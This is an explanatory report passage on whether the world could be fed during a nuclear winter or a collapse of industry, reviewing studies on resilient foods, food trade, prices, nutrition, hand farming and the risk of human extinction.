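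A complete design prepared in advance should save less than the 6.4 months saved by one that engineers had already built and corrected. In Richards's schedule, cutting engineering time by a quarter saves half a month if nothing else changes. A complete design would probably save more than that, because once builders had shortened the other steps, they might be waiting for the drawings. Choosing sites and agreeing contracts in advance might save another few weeks.

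Storing more grain would give proportionally more time to build the factories. With 13% waste, each extra month of food for the United States would take about 7 million tonnes. Matching the 6.4 months gained from a working plant would take about 45 million tonnes, a third of the maize that went into American biofuel in 2022. Unlike a design or a pilot plant, the grain would still be useful if the factories opened late or did not work.

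The same approach would be much harder for India. To extend its reserves from 4 months of food to 24, it would have to store about 600 million tonnes of extra grain, well over a year's cereal harvest.

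## Could the combined food supply feed everyone?

No single resilient food could feed the world through a severe nuclear winter. In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) calculated how many people the main resilient foods could feed when combined with ordinary harvests, livestock and stored food. They modelled the usual worst case, 150 Tg of soot, month by month for ten years, first with each country relying on its own food and then with all countries sharing. They found that the world could produce enough for everyone, but only if countries kept trading and quickly scaled up all the resilient foods.

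### How the model works

The model starts with the population, farms and food stores of 2020. It lowers harvests, grass growth and fish catches by the amounts that Xia's team estimated for a 150 Tg war beginning in May. It then uses linear programming, the method behind the New Zealand crop study, to decide when people should eat each food. The aim is to make the hungriest month as well supplied as possible:

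maximise z

subject to: food for people in month m ≥ z × food needed in month m, for m = 1 to 120

The variable z is the share of calorie needs met in the worst month, with needs set at 2,100 kcal per person per day. Rivers and colleagues take a z of 51% to mean that 51% of people get a full ration and the rest get nothing. If everyone shared equally, each person would get about 1,070 kcal a day, and most would eventually starve.

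This aim favours saving food for later. Suppose harvests covered 20% of needs for five years and the stores held one year's food. If people ate the stores in the first year, z would be 20%. If they spread them over all 60 months, the stores would add another 20% (12 ÷ 60), and z would be 40%. The study estimates that the world's stores in May hold 12 months of rations before waste. This is more than the usual estimate of six to nine months because the team estimated each country's stores for that month instead of adding up each country's yearly low.

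In the model, stored food eaten in one month is unavailable later, and crops can't be eaten before harvest. Seaweed can supply at most 10% of calories, and harvesting it leaves less to grow the next month. Factories for wood sugar and microbial protein open on a fixed schedule. If two plans feed the same share of people in the worst month, the model chooses the one in which people eat more outdoor crops and stored food. If the plans are still tied, it chooses the one with the steadier supply.

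### What each measure adds

The table shows the share of people who could eat a full ration in the worst month. Each row adds a measure to those above it. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Simple adaptations | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing | 37% | – |
| People before animals and fuel | 51% | 69% |
| All five resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

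The simple adaptations are to stop making biofuel from food crops after six months, stop feeding those crops to animals after twelve months, and waste less food. Rationing means saving stored food and preserved meat for the coldest years. Putting people before animals and fuel means that no edible crops go to feed or biofuel in any month when people would otherwise go short of food, and that farmers breed only dairy animals. The five resilient foods are relocated crops, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood, and microbes fed on natural gas.

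Without trade, 32% to 85% of people would go unfed, depending on how well countries adapted. Adding only one resilient food to the 51% case would help another 2 to 6% of people. With today's population, the best case without trade would leave about 2.7 billion people without food.

Without trade or resilient foods, 51% of people could eat. Trade alone would raise this to 69% and resilient foods alone to 68%, but together they would add 58 percentage points. Much of the extra gain comes from moving surpluses. Without trade, a country that grows twice what it needs still feeds only its own people, so the study caps each country at 100%. Seaweed, relocated crops and greenhouses help tropical countries most, while factory foods help colder countries where the ground would freeze. Some places would run short before either kind of food arrived. Nigeria, which has small stores and a late growing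 season, would be short of food within six months.

Even at present, some countries could not feed themselves without trade. In the model, 94% of people would be fed if trade stopped but harvests were normal, given the simple adaptations, rationing and priority for people over animals and fuel. Xia's team got a similar result for a halt in trade without a war.

These figures measure famine and are little help in judging the risk of extinction, because even 15% of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people. They also don't show whether civilisation would keep functioning, since the model leaves out riots, migration, further fighting and economic collapse. Rivers and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as upper bounds, especially for the cases without trade.

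### How much could go wrong

The best case has a small margin. Resilient foods raise the share from 69% to 109%, and at least 31 of those 40 points are needed to feed everyone. If the foods delivered a quarter less than the model assumes, and nothing else changed, there would not be quite enough food.

The assumed scale is very ambitious. The table's figures for plastic film and seed potatoes are based on about 1.8 tonnes of film and 2 tonnes of seed potatoes per hectare.

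| Food | What the model assumes | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | 2,100 km² of new farms a day | 70,000 tonnes of rope a day, about 300 times the output in 2016 |
| Greenhouses | 190 million hectares | 340 million tonnes of film, about four-fifths of the plastic the world makes in a year |
| Relocated crops | A new mix of crops after ten months, with potatoes on 14% of cropland instead of 1.7% | 350 million tonnes of seed potatoes, nearly a year's world crop |
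| Wood sugar | Two-thirds of paper mills converted, starting after two months | Conversions that nobody has carried out on this scale |
| Microbes fed on gas | The rate of construction in the 2022 methane study | Plants at less than half the price that Synonym Bio estimated, ready in about half the time |

The rope shortage would be easier to solve than the seed potato shortage, because the world already makes enough of the polymer and would mainly lack machines to twist it. To have enough seed potatoes, people would have to save almost the whole crop for planting while they were hungry. Farmers could start with a smaller area and multiply the tubers over two or three seasons, but that would take longer than ten months.

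Other assumptions are cautious. In the model, relocation raises the worst year's harvest from 11% of normal to 17%, a gain of about half, but a later study by Blouin and colleagues found that it could double production. The model also leaves out newly cleared farmland. Better results from relocation or some extra farmland might make up for the failure of one resilient food.

A more serious omission is that the model does not cover a loss of trade in fertiliser, seed or pesticides, even in the case without trade in food. It assumes 100 kg of nitrogen fertiliser per hectare, about what Indian farmers used in 2017. The team also expects the resilient foods to need $30 million to $300 million for research and trial plants before the catastrophe.

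### Would countries keep trading?

In the model's best case, food goes wherever people need it, regardless of borders, prices or politics. Jehn and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked what would happen to the trade routes that exist now. They used 2022 data on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. If a country buys 60% of its wheat from a supplier that loses 90% of its crop, and 40% from one that loses 20%, its imports fall by

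(0.6 × 90%) + (0.4 × 20%) = 62%

In a war that produced 37 Tg of soot, most countries would lose 50 to 100% of their imports. Türkiye would lose about 8 million tonnes of wheat, a year's ration for 37 million people. At 150 Tg, imports would almost stop for most countries. These losses would come from the cold, which hits the big exporters hardest. If the countries at war also stopped trading, the trade network would barely change further, since most of their exports would already be gone.

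Australia would be the last major wheat exporter, and if it stopped selling, the world wheat trade would effectively end. The rice trade would shrink less, with imports typically falling by 30 to 50%, because India, the largest exporter, would stay fairly warm. Nearly every country in the Northern Hemisphere would lose most or all of its maize imports.

The model allows no new trade routes or crops, so it does not rule out Rivers and colleagues' best case. But it shows that keeping existing trade open would not be enough. Much of the world's grain now moves from cool northern countries to warmer ones, and in a nuclear winter much of the food would have to move in the opposite direction. Indonesia might sell dried seaweed to Europe, or Brazil might sell potatoes to the United States. Merchants would have to find new partners, ships and ports within about a year, and countries that had always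 imported food would have to agree to export it.

Jehn and colleagues also left out export bans, so they call their estimated losses a minimum. In the rice crisis of 2007–08, India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales even though the world had just harvested a record crop, and the price roughly tripled within months. Martin and Anderson (2012), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, estimated that governments' efforts to shield their own markets caused 45% of the rise. Each ban kept rice cheap at home but raised the price everywhere else, which gave other exporters a reason to do the same. Countries also restricted food exports early in the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

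Rivers and colleagues accept that most food trade would probably stop unless governments had agreed beforehand to protect it. They think knowledge of resilient foods would help, because a government that knows it can produce more next year has less reason to hoard this year. That is plausible, but governments banned exports during the rice crisis even though there was no shortage, which is evidence against relying on it. A better reason for hope is that many countries would have something to sell. A country with a long coast could soon grow more seaweed than its people could eat, and might trade it for protein or fuel.

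The war itself might also damage trade. *Resilience Reconsidered* (2025) suggests that even a limited nuclear war could target ports and narrow sea passages. Ordinary wars already target them. Werz's *Hunger Warfare and a Fertilizer Crisis Are Straining Global Food Supplies* describes how Russia attacked cargo ships in the Ukrainian port of Odesa in July 2026, and how Ukraine responded by damaging two grain terminals in the Russian port of Novorossiysk. By November, conflict threatened three major sea corridors for food, fuel and fertiliser at once, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Making of a Global Hunger Crisis*. Most cereal trade has nevertheless continued, but exporters still have grain this year, and most of them would lack it in a nuclear winter.

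Damage could spread through banks and power grids as well as ports. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reviewed earlier research on the economic and financial effects of nuclear war. They called for an urgent reassessment because decades of globalisation have tied countries more closely together. In October 2026, NTI published *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* by Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security. Ritchie argues that even a "limited" exchange could sharply raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from the fighting, just when governments were most needed. He draws together research on disasters and collapse, but his paper is stronger on how such failures could spread than on how likely they are. If he is right, the food model's assumption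 of working markets and factories would fail first, and the 109% figure would no longer hold.

### What food would cost

Economists have mainly studied the mildest war, with 5 Tg of soot. Hochman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war*, found that the world's food supply would fall by only a few per cent if trade stayed strong, but that the loss would be several times larger if exporting countries kept their food and trade became unstable.

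Hochman, Zhang and colleagues use a model in which farmers respond to prices. When maize becomes scarce and expensive, farmers grow more of it and spend more on labour and fertiliser, and livestock producers use less maize. In an earlier draft, *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of a regional nuclear war* (2021), less than 20% of the fall in yields carries through to final output. Because land makes up only about 16% of the cost of growing crops, a 10% fall in yield per hectare raises costs in the model by only about 1.6%, and farmers can make up much of the loss with other inputs.

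This result probably overstates how well farmers could adapt. Extra labour and fertiliser can only partly make up for lost sunlight and warmth, and the draft assumes that farmers can switch crops at once, with no extra cost and no shortage of seed or knowledge. The economists treat their result as the optimistic end of a range and the crop models, in which farmers change nothing, as the other end. Neither end applies directly to a 150 Tg winter, in which much of the northern farmland would produce nothing, however high food prices rose.

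In *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026) modelled how cereal production, consumption and storage would adjust to longer and deeper losses. They found that market incentives would protect consumption better than earlier estimates had suggested, but prices would still rise steeply, more than tenfold in several scenarios. Wrong forecasts made the harm worse, and underestimating the loss did more damage than overestimating it because people ate too much too early.

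At $200 a tonne, a daily ration of 600 grams of grain costs about 12 cents before milling and transport. A tenfold price rise would bring that to $1.20. Roughly 800 million people live below the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. Because that line is adjusted for local prices, it is often worth far less than $3 at market exchange rates, so grain alone could take most or all of their income. Buying their ration at that price would cost about $350 billion a year, or 0.3% of the world's present output. Governments could afford this if their economies were still working, but if there were too little food overall, the money would help the poor only by bidding food away from animals, fuel and richer consumers.

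High prices also drive adaptation in the study by Rivers and colleagues. They assume that food prices at least triple, which cuts household waste by about four-fifths and makes biofuel and grain-fed meat unprofitable. But their model assumes everyone can still buy food at those prices. In practice, a government would have to let prices rise enough to bring about these changes while giving poor people rations or money. Britain managed something like this in the Second World War. Farmers switched from animals to staple crops and favoured milk over meat, while rationing and price controls improved the diets of the poorest. But Britain also imported a great deal of food, which it could not count on doing in a nuclear winter.

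### Who has checked these results

Much of this research comes from one organisation, ALLFED. Eleven of the Rivers study's twelve authors list it as an affiliation, and it paid for the work. Denkenberger is a co-author of that study, Jehn's trade study and Hinge's price study. ALLFED campaigns for governments to invest in resilient foods, so it has an interest in showing that they could work, which is a reason to want outside checks. However, it has also published unwelcome results, including its finding that famine would be likely without trade.

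Other researchers have confirmed some of these findings better than others. Several crop models project that a 150 Tg winter would destroy most of the harvest, but the studies are not fully independent. Lili Xia, who led the best-known famine study, also co-authored the maize study by Shi and colleagues, and most of the teams use climate simulations from the same group. Rivers and colleagues found that 15% of people could eat if nobody adapted, compared with 19% in Xia's study, but they used Xia's harvest losses, so the similar result mainly confirms the arithmetic.

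The importance of trade has stronger support. Xia's team found that trade was important by comparing national food supplies, and Hochman's team, which also included Xia and Robock, reached the same conclusion with a global economic model.

Nobody outside ALLFED appears to have repeated the estimates of how fast seaweed farms, greenhouses and sugar factories could expand. The one detailed outside check is Richards's work on microbes fed on natural gas, which gave much higher costs and longer building times than ALLFED's researchers had estimated. If the estimates for the other foods needed similar corrections, there would not be enough food for everyone even with trade. The model's code is public, so other researchers could test this with their own costs and schedules.

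According to Existential Crunch, the main gap in the research is what would make a good or bad outcome more likely. The models compare a world that adapts with one that does not, but they do not estimate how likely either is.

### Vitamins, fat and protein

All these percentages measure only calories. Rivers and colleagues assume that a diet with enough calories would also be healthy, based on *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022), which also came from the ALLFED group. Pham and colleagues designed diets of resilient foods for different stages of a nuclear winter. The diets met most nutritional needs but were short of vitamins D, E and K. They judged that these shortages could become chronic but need not be life-threatening if governments had prepared and responded well.

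Planners would have to make sure people got enough fat. Wheat and potatoes contain very little, and 2,100 kcal of wheat provides only about 10 grams of the 35 grams a day that Richards takes as a minimum. The main remedy is to grow more rapeseed, and the Rivers study raises its share of cropland from 2.5% to 7%, or about 100 million hectares. At normal yields, this would produce roughly 28 grams of oil per person per day, which is just enough when added to the fat in wheat. Yields in a nuclear winter could be much lower, and farmers on the coldest land would harvest nothing, so people would also need synthetic fat, milk or oil from other crops.

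Wheat gives the most protein per hectare of the crops the team would move, and microbes could add more protein. Cows could also help if farmers fed them grass and crop residues that people can't eat. A kilogram of this feed yields about 400 kcal and 21 grams of protein as milk, but only 22 kcal and 2 grams as beef. In the model, farmers therefore keep breeding dairy animals and stop breeding others.

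People need such small amounts of vitamins that factories could make enough for everyone. At the intakes recommended for American adults, the whole world needs about 45 tonnes of vitamin D a year (two or three lorry loads), 300 tonnes of vitamin K and 45,000 tonnes of vitamin E. Chemical companies already make tens of thousands of tonnes of vitamin E a year, mostly for animal feed, and with fewer animals to feed, more of it could go to people. The rapeseed oil would also supply about a third of the vitamin E needed. Green leaves are rich in vitamin K, and fish and UV-treated mushrooms can provide vitamin D.

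Distribution would be the harder part, especially in low-income regions. Deficiencies in iron, zinc and vitamin A are already common there, and many families could afford only the cheapest staple once prices rose. Lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes measles more deadly. Health services already give young children high-dose vitamin A capsules every four to six months, and millers in many countries add iron and B vitamins to flour. Both methods could continue cheaply in a famine if the supplies still arrived.

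Seaweed creates the opposite problem, too much iodine. Rivers and colleagues treat 1 to 2 milligrams a day as safe, while official upper limits for adults range from 0.6 milligrams in Europe to 1.1 in the United States. Even with a limit of 2 milligrams, people who got a tenth of their ration from seaweed would have to choose low-iodine species or boil what they ate.

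## Producing food if electricity and industry fail

Plans for feeding the world through a nuclear winter rely on working industry. Seaweed farmers would burn coal to dry their harvest, greenhouse builders would need factory-made film, and microbes fed on natural gas would need pipelines, chillers and steady power. Losing infrastructure would rule out most of these methods even with normal sunlight, and a full-scale nuclear war could reduce sunlight and disable industry at the same time.

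### What could stop industry

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) write in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that all four proposed causes of an infrastructure loss would bring down the electricity grid. The electromagnetic pulse from a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could affect the whole contiguous United States. Repairs would be slow because manufacturers often build large transformers to order, which takes 12 to 24 months.

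A solar storm could damage the same transformers. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that two storms in the past 2,000 years were much stronger than any that modern society has faced. But *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a paper on rare disasters, cites studies that give reason to doubt that such storms would cause very long power cuts.

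Attacks on power grids have so far done only local damage. According to *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, a sniper attack on a Californian substation in 2013 disabled 17 transformers, and repairs and improvements took about a month. A computer virus has also cut off power in part of Ukraine. A worldwide failure would require coordinated attacks on many grids. A pandemic could cause one only if it were much deadlier than COVID-19.

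Most of these events would hit some regions much harder than others. Moersdorf and colleagues studied a global failure because it is the worst case.

### Moving food without power

Cities would run short of food long before the next harvest. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a model linking the electricity grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. They tested it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, then used it to simulate two disasters in the United States.

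In the first simulation, a cyberattack badly damaged the grid, and engineers restored it within weeks or months. Food consumption dropped substantially, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared equally. In the second, an electromagnetic pulse hit most of the contiguous United States and recovery took a year, which could cause famine.

The United States has enough stored crops to last about 20 months, even at the yearly low, so a famine within a year would come from failures to move and process food. Most of the stored calories are maize and soybeans in silos, and people in cities could not eat them without lorries to deliver them and mills to grind them, or at least fuel to cook them.

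### Harvests without fertiliser, fuel or pumps

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far yields would fall if farmers lost their industrial inputs. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across at the Equator. For each cell they collected the yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans around 2010, along with the local climate and soil, and the use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. No world map of farm machinery exists, so they inferred it from how farmers till the soil. They then fitted this equation for each crop:

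ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The x terms are the inputs and growing conditions, and the β terms measure how strongly each one is associated with higher yields. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If irrigation raised yields by 25% and fertiliser raised them by 50%, a farmer with both would harvest 1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875 times as much as a farmer with neither. Losing both would cut the harvest by 47%.

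The team fitted the equations to 80% of the cells and tested them on the rest, then changed the inputs to match a catastrophe. In the scenario's first year, farmers can still run their machines, because the world's farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year and stocks above ground include 147 million tonnes of diesel. Leftover nitrogen fertiliser covers only about an eighth of normal use, and electric and diesel irrigation pumps stop at once. From the second year, the only nitrogen comes from the manure of draft cattle. One animal for every 5 hectares supplies about 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, compared with the 100 kg used in the model of the combined food supply.

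| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

García Martínez and colleagues put the yield loss for wheat without any industrial inputs at 37%, but only for the first year. Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall heavily once tractors stop running. Rice suffers nearly all of its loss in the first year, probably because it depends more on irrigation and fertiliser than on machinery.

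Yields fall most where farming is most industrialized. Once stocks of industrial inputs run out, yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by about 44% in Europe and South America. Africa loses about 26% on average over the two phases, because many African farmers already use few of these inputs. Some areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose 75%.

These estimates are probably too low. The team had no suitable data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' skills. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed that they buy every year, and seed saved from hybrids usually yields less. The model also implies that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, which is hard to believe. The equations also compare different places. A farm in Iowa that had just lost its tractors would have none of the tools, animals or people used to working without one that are found on a farm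 in Malawi that has never had a tractor.

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, an older paper by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, estimates the loss at about 60%, based on yields before industrialisation. American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below the world average in 2000, and Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40% below it.

Either loss would be a disaster, but the remaining food would meet much of the world's need if people ate it directly. A 45% loss would leave about 1,650 million tonnes of the 2026 cereal harvest, enough for 90% of a full ration for everyone before waste. Soybeans, potatoes, oils and other crops would add to that. In an infrastructure loss without a nuclear winter, the main questions are whether people could do the farm work and transport the food.

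### Farming by hand

Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that a farmer without machines can grow 4 hectares of wheat, enough to feed about 20 people. At that rate, the world's 1,725 million hectares of cropland would need about 430 million farmers. Roughly twice that many people already work in agriculture, but most of them live in poorer countries. The United States would need 30 million people to farm the roughly 120 million hectares of crops it harvests by hand, and fewer than 3 million work on its farms now.

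Animals could do some of the farm work. Cole and colleagues count 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cropland. Before industrialisation, a draft animal typically worked 7.4 hectares. But most modern cattle have never pulled a plough, and farmers would have to make the ploughs and harnesses. Moersdorf and colleagues think the first year would be critical because the remaining diesel would give people one season to make tools and learn new methods.

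To keep the soil fertile, farmers could plant beans and peas among their other crops, return human and animal waste to the fields, and spread wood ash, which supplies potassium but little phosphorus. They could keep some animals on land too poor for crops. Without refrigeration, people would have to dry meat and other food over wood fires. Grain is easier to keep, and Richards notes that people in the past stored it underground for more than ten years.

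Cole and colleagues calculate that farming at pre-industrial yields would still supply 115% of the world's needs if people stopped feeding crops to animals, made no biofuel and halved their waste. Some continents would have far more than others.

| Continent | Food produced per person (kcal a day) | Months of stored food | People who would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 | 400 million in |
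| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 | none |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 | 280 million out |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 | none |
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 | 40 million in |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 | 160 million out |

Africa falls short here even though its yields drop least, because it starts with less food per person. It would also have the least time to respond.

Cole and colleagues propose moving people to North America and Oceania on wind-powered ships, partly because those regions might lack farm workers. Shipping grain from those regions instead would be less disruptive. Feeding 440 million people takes about 96 million tonnes of grain a year, under a fifth of today's cereal trade. Either plan needs ships that can sail without fuel, ports that can load them by hand, and governments willing to give up food or take in millions of people.

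The same group concluded in *Non food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) that nearly everyone could have water, sanitation, shelter, health care and transport in the short and medium term. Both studies cover what is technically possible and leave politics aside. In practice, hundreds of millions of city dwellers would have to find land, tools and someone to teach them to farm within a few months.

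### Growing food in and around cities

City people could also grow some food where they live. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, studied Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of 91,800 people, which is close to the worldwide median city size of about 85,000. They considered a loss of trade, which would cut off imported fuel but leave local machinery working.

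A study of one city measured the unpaved ground on a random sample of house plots in Google Earth images, leaving out trees and driveways, and added parks, school grounds, sports fields and golf courses. It then looked for the crops that would provide enough energy and protein from the least land. In a normal climate, peas were the best choice, and growing them on all the available ground would feed only about 20% of the residents.

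Another 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside the city would feed the rest. The tractors would need 118 litres of biodiesel per hectare, and a hectare of canola yields 1,228 litres, so the fuel would take

(1,140 × 118) ÷ 1,228 ≈ 110 hectares

If New Zealand made biodiesel from canola, a shortage of imported fuel need not stop its farmers from growing enough food. Wheat needs only 43 litres of fuel per hectare. Growing enough wheat for the whole country would take about 5 million litres, which about 4,100 hectares of canola could supply. The country would still need a refinery for the biodiesel and more fuel to carry food to distant cities.

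If losing industry cut potato yields by 45%, the city's farmers would have to plant more land, about 2,100 hectares, and do much of the work by hand. The pair's earlier figures for wheat and carrots imply that feeding the whole city would take about 5,400 hectares in a 150 Tg nuclear winter with industry intact. Both areas would fit within Palmerston North's official limits, which cover 39,500 hectares.

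Palmerston North has low houses with gardens, plenty of rain and farmland at its edge, but few large cities have these advantages. A study of Sydney estimated that urban plots could feed 34% of residents, but Boyd and Wilson think it probably overestimated the garden space. In dense cities, tall buildings shade the ground, and some urban soil is contaminated. The world has about 64 million hectares of urban land, while meeting the demand for cereals takes about 660 million.

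### Losing sunlight and industry together

Denkenberger and colleagues roughly estimate a 1% chance this century of losing both industry and half the sunlight. They start from a 1% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and suppose that one in a hundred such wars would have both effects. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, so the result shows only that the risk might be worth preparing for.

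The cold would also damage infrastructure that survived the war. In Existential Crunch, Jehn describes a 2026 study by Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues, who found that frost would reach deeper into the ground and probably disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Other researchers think countries could protect their water systems with enough measures. Sea ice could also close several important ports.

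Studies of crop relocation suggest that if farmers still had fertiliser and machines, the worst year's harvest in a 150 Tg winter would be between 17% and 30% of normal. If losing fertiliser and machines cut yields by a further 45%, the harvest would be roughly 9 to 17% of normal. For cereals, that is 280 to 500 million tonnes, enough for 1.3 to 2.3 billion people. The harvest might be larger than this, because crops in dim light cannot use as much fertiliser and so would lose less without it. But farmers would struggle to relocate crops at all if nobody could ship the seed.

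Denkenberger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that everyone could eat, given minimal preparation. They assume that half the sunlight gets through, and they combine these foods:

| Food | How people would get it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stored food | Grain stores, shops, warehouses and homes | 6 months for everyone |
| Leaf extract | Press it out of dead leaves by hand | 1.5 years for everyone |
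| Mushrooms on leaves | Grow them indoors on leaf waste and other dead leaves | 3 years for everyone |
| Mushrooms on logs | Drill holes in dead trees and insert spawn | 3 years for everyone |
| Fish | Fit cargo ships with sails and fishing gear | Up to 40% of needs for 2.5 years |
| Hardy crops | Plant seed from the Tibetan plateau across the tropics | Enough for everyone after about 3 years |

Cattle and rabbits would eat wood that mushrooms had softened. Tibetan crops would suit the tropics in a nuclear winter because they already tolerate cold and strong ultraviolet light. Tibet has only about 25,000 square kilometres of cropland, but if each seed planted yielded about 16 more for planting each year, the crops could cover the tropics in about three years.

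The world has about 90 billion tonnes of leaves and other soft plant matter. If half is safe to eat and people can extract 5% of its dry weight as food, they would get 2.25 billion tonnes, more than the roughly 1.5 billion tonnes humanity needs each year. Both percentages are guesses, and toxins could make the safe share smaller.

Growing mushrooms would require drilling holes by hand, at about a minute each, so each person drilling could feed only 1.4 people. Felling all the tropical trees would use about 80% of the world's stored petrol. Driving a billion people 4,000 km to the forests would use 18% of the stored diesel, which farmers would also need for their last season with tractors. One proposal for moving food inland is to take the engines out of cars and have cattle pull them. On flat roads, one animal could pull two loaded cars.

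Denkenberger and colleagues describe their calculations as accurate to within a factor of ten, though they expect errors to partly cancel when they add several foods together. Their total is about twice what people need, so with a much smaller error, people could face famine even if the calculations show a surplus. The study makes a good case that dead plants, fish and hardy crops hold enough calories, but it is much weaker evidence that billions of people could collect them in time, during or just after a war.

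### What small groups could make

Richards asks what survivors could produce if society had collapsed and no crops could grow. This scenario is harsher than losing infrastructure in normal weather, when a small group could farm. It is closer to the combined catastrophe in places too cold for crops.

Power would be the first difficulty. A typical American nuclear power station could power factories making protein for 37 million people, but it needs new fuel every 18 to 24 months, and important parts of most power stations last only two to five years. The largest American microgrid, a local network that can run separately from the national grid, could power a factory feeding about 290,000 people. Richards doubts that a small group could keep such equipment working.

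Backup generators would not last either. The United States has about 4 million, and running one continuously would wear it out in one to three and a half years. Richards calculates that the country's diesel would power them all for less than a day, but seems to have inverted the fuel consumption rate, using 13.5 gallons per kilowatt-hour instead of about 13.5 kilowatt-hours per gallon. With the correct rate, the diesel would last about nine days, which is still too short to help much.

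Without power, survivors could turn to several foods, each with a serious drawback:

- **Mushrooms** need 5 to 10 tonnes of fresh wood per person a year for oyster mushrooms, and several times more for shiitake. In one shiitake trial, 30% of the attempts produced nothing.
- **Duckweed**, a floating plant rich in omega-3 fat, could feed a person from 100 square metres of well-fertilised pond, but would need 1,000 to 10,000 in ordinary fresh water.
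- **Termites** turn wood into food efficiently, but one person would need more than 100 colonies, which take about five years to mature.
- **Fungi grown on peat** would need 1.2 to 1.8 tonnes of peat per person a year, and hundreds of kilograms of acid and fertiliser that only a few sites hold.
- **Fish** have fed some Arctic peoples almost entirely, but few people today know how to catch and prepare enough of them.

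Richards and Denkenberger's group agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both expect fermentation on natural gas to fail without industry, and both rely instead on stored grain, dead wood and food from the sea. Their estimates of mushroom yields are also compatible. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that 1% of the energy in wood becomes food, so each person would need about 21 tonnes of dry wood a year. That is more wood than Richards estimates for oyster mushrooms and close to the average for shiitake in the trial with the failures.

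Denkenberger's group and Richards disagree about what people could organise. Denkenberger's group imagines ships crossing oceans and a billion people drilling logs under some kind of plan, while Richards imagines isolated groups who cannot get spare parts or expert help. Richards calls the result precarious, like the life of past hunter-gatherers. Stored grain could give such groups time to learn. In September, the average off-farm grain store in the United States holds enough calories to feed 1,000 people for more than 20 years, if the grain kept that long and nobody else had taken it.

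## Could such a famine end in human extinction?

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one killing 99% of people and one killing everyone. He expected most readers to see the bigger gap between peace and the first war. He thought the gap between the two wars was far bigger, because extinction would also remove everyone who might have lived later, and civilisation so far may be only a small part of what it could become.

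The second war would leave no survivors, so the population could never recover. With today's population of 8.3 billion, the first war would leave 83 million people. If their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8.3 billion after about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to growth rates before modern medicine, it would take about 4,600 years.

Carl Shulman quoted Parfit on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2012 and noted that many writers had discussed the ethics but almost none had asked how likely a nuclear war was to kill everyone. He put that question to Luke Oman.

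### Oman's estimate and the Toba eruption

Oman put the chance that a 150 Tg nuclear winter would cause human extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Eruptions like that of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, must have happened many times over tens of millions of years without wiping out humanity's ancestors. The risk from each one must therefore have been low, and modern people have better technology. Oman thought a war in the Northern Hemisphere might have a 20–30% chance of making the climate there materially worse than after Toba, but only about a 1–5% chance of doing so in the Southern Hemisphere, where Oman expected humanity's survival to be decided.

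Past eruptions alone cannot justify such a low figure. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that eruptions of Toba's size occur once every 60,000 to 6 million years, which implies between 5 and 500 of them in 30 million years. Even if each of 500 eruptions had a 0.6% chance of causing extinction, there would be a 5% chance of surviving them all. The record therefore cannot rule out a risk of about 1 in 170 per eruption, and if there were only five eruptions, it cannot rule out much higher risks. The record may also make eruptions look safer than they were, because people can only look back on a history in which their ancestors survived. The rest of Oman's confidence comes from judgement about technology and the Southern Hemisphere.

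Oman acknowledged these limits. The estimate was a first attempt, although two colleagues also thought the chance of extinction was very low. Oman's largest doubt was about the Toba eruption. Some researchers had suggested that it nearly wiped out humanity, leaving a population bottleneck, while others had found that it cooled the climate less than Oman assumed. If both were right, modest cooling nearly caused human extinction, and a nuclear winter would be considerably more dangerous than Oman's figure implies.

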